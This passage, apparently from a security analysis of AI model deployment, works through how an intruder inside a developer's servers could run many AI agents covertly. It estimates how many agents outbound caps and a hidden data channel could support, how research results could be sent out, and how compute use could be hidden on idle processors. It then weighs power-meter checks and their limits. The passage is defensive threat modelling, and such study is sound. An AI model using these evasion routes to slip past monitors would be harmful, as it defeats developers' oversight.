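An outbound cap does little against this. Suppose an agent generates 50 tokens per second around the clock and has to send a tenth of them as commands to outside computers. It would send 432,000 tokens a day, or about 2 megabytes of plain text. The one-year cap of 340 megabytes a day would be enough for about 157 such agents if the intruder used all of it.

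Output verification would catch commands that the intruder put openly into customers' answers, but in the worked example it still let out 2.15 gigabytes of hidden data each day. At 1.37 bits per token, one agent's daily commands compress to 74 kilobytes, so the hidden channel could direct about 29,000 agents. The same channel would need 58 days to carry the compressed weights. As the developer gets better at slowing theft, using the model where it is becomes more attractive to an intruder.

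The intruder might not need to send many commands from outside. They could use the model for AI research, for example by having it work on a better training method for a week, and send out only the finished description. A 100-kilobyte description would be as large as 50 ordinary answers. To a state that already has computers and a good model of its own, it might be worth nearly as much as the weights.

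Processor time is harder to hide than text. The example service can generate about 7 million tokens per second at its peak, so 1,400 agents generating 50 tokens per second each would use 1 percent of its capacity, not counting the work of reading prompts. But the service needs only a third of that capacity on average, so the intruder could run the agents on idle processors without slowing down any customer.

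The developer can look for this by comparing the tokens in the guard's log with the electricity each server uses, measured by a meter that the server cannot alter. The comparison is harder because servers also use electricity on hidden reasoning, which the guard never sees, and, in some reproducible systems, on dummy entries that keep batches the same size. A separate controller could cut power to idle processors, which would leave the intruder fewer processors to use but make the service slower to respond to a surge in demand. The checks also have to be frequent, because if staff compare the totals once a day, an intruder could have up to 24 hours, long enough for an agent to finish a typical successful attack on AISI's network.
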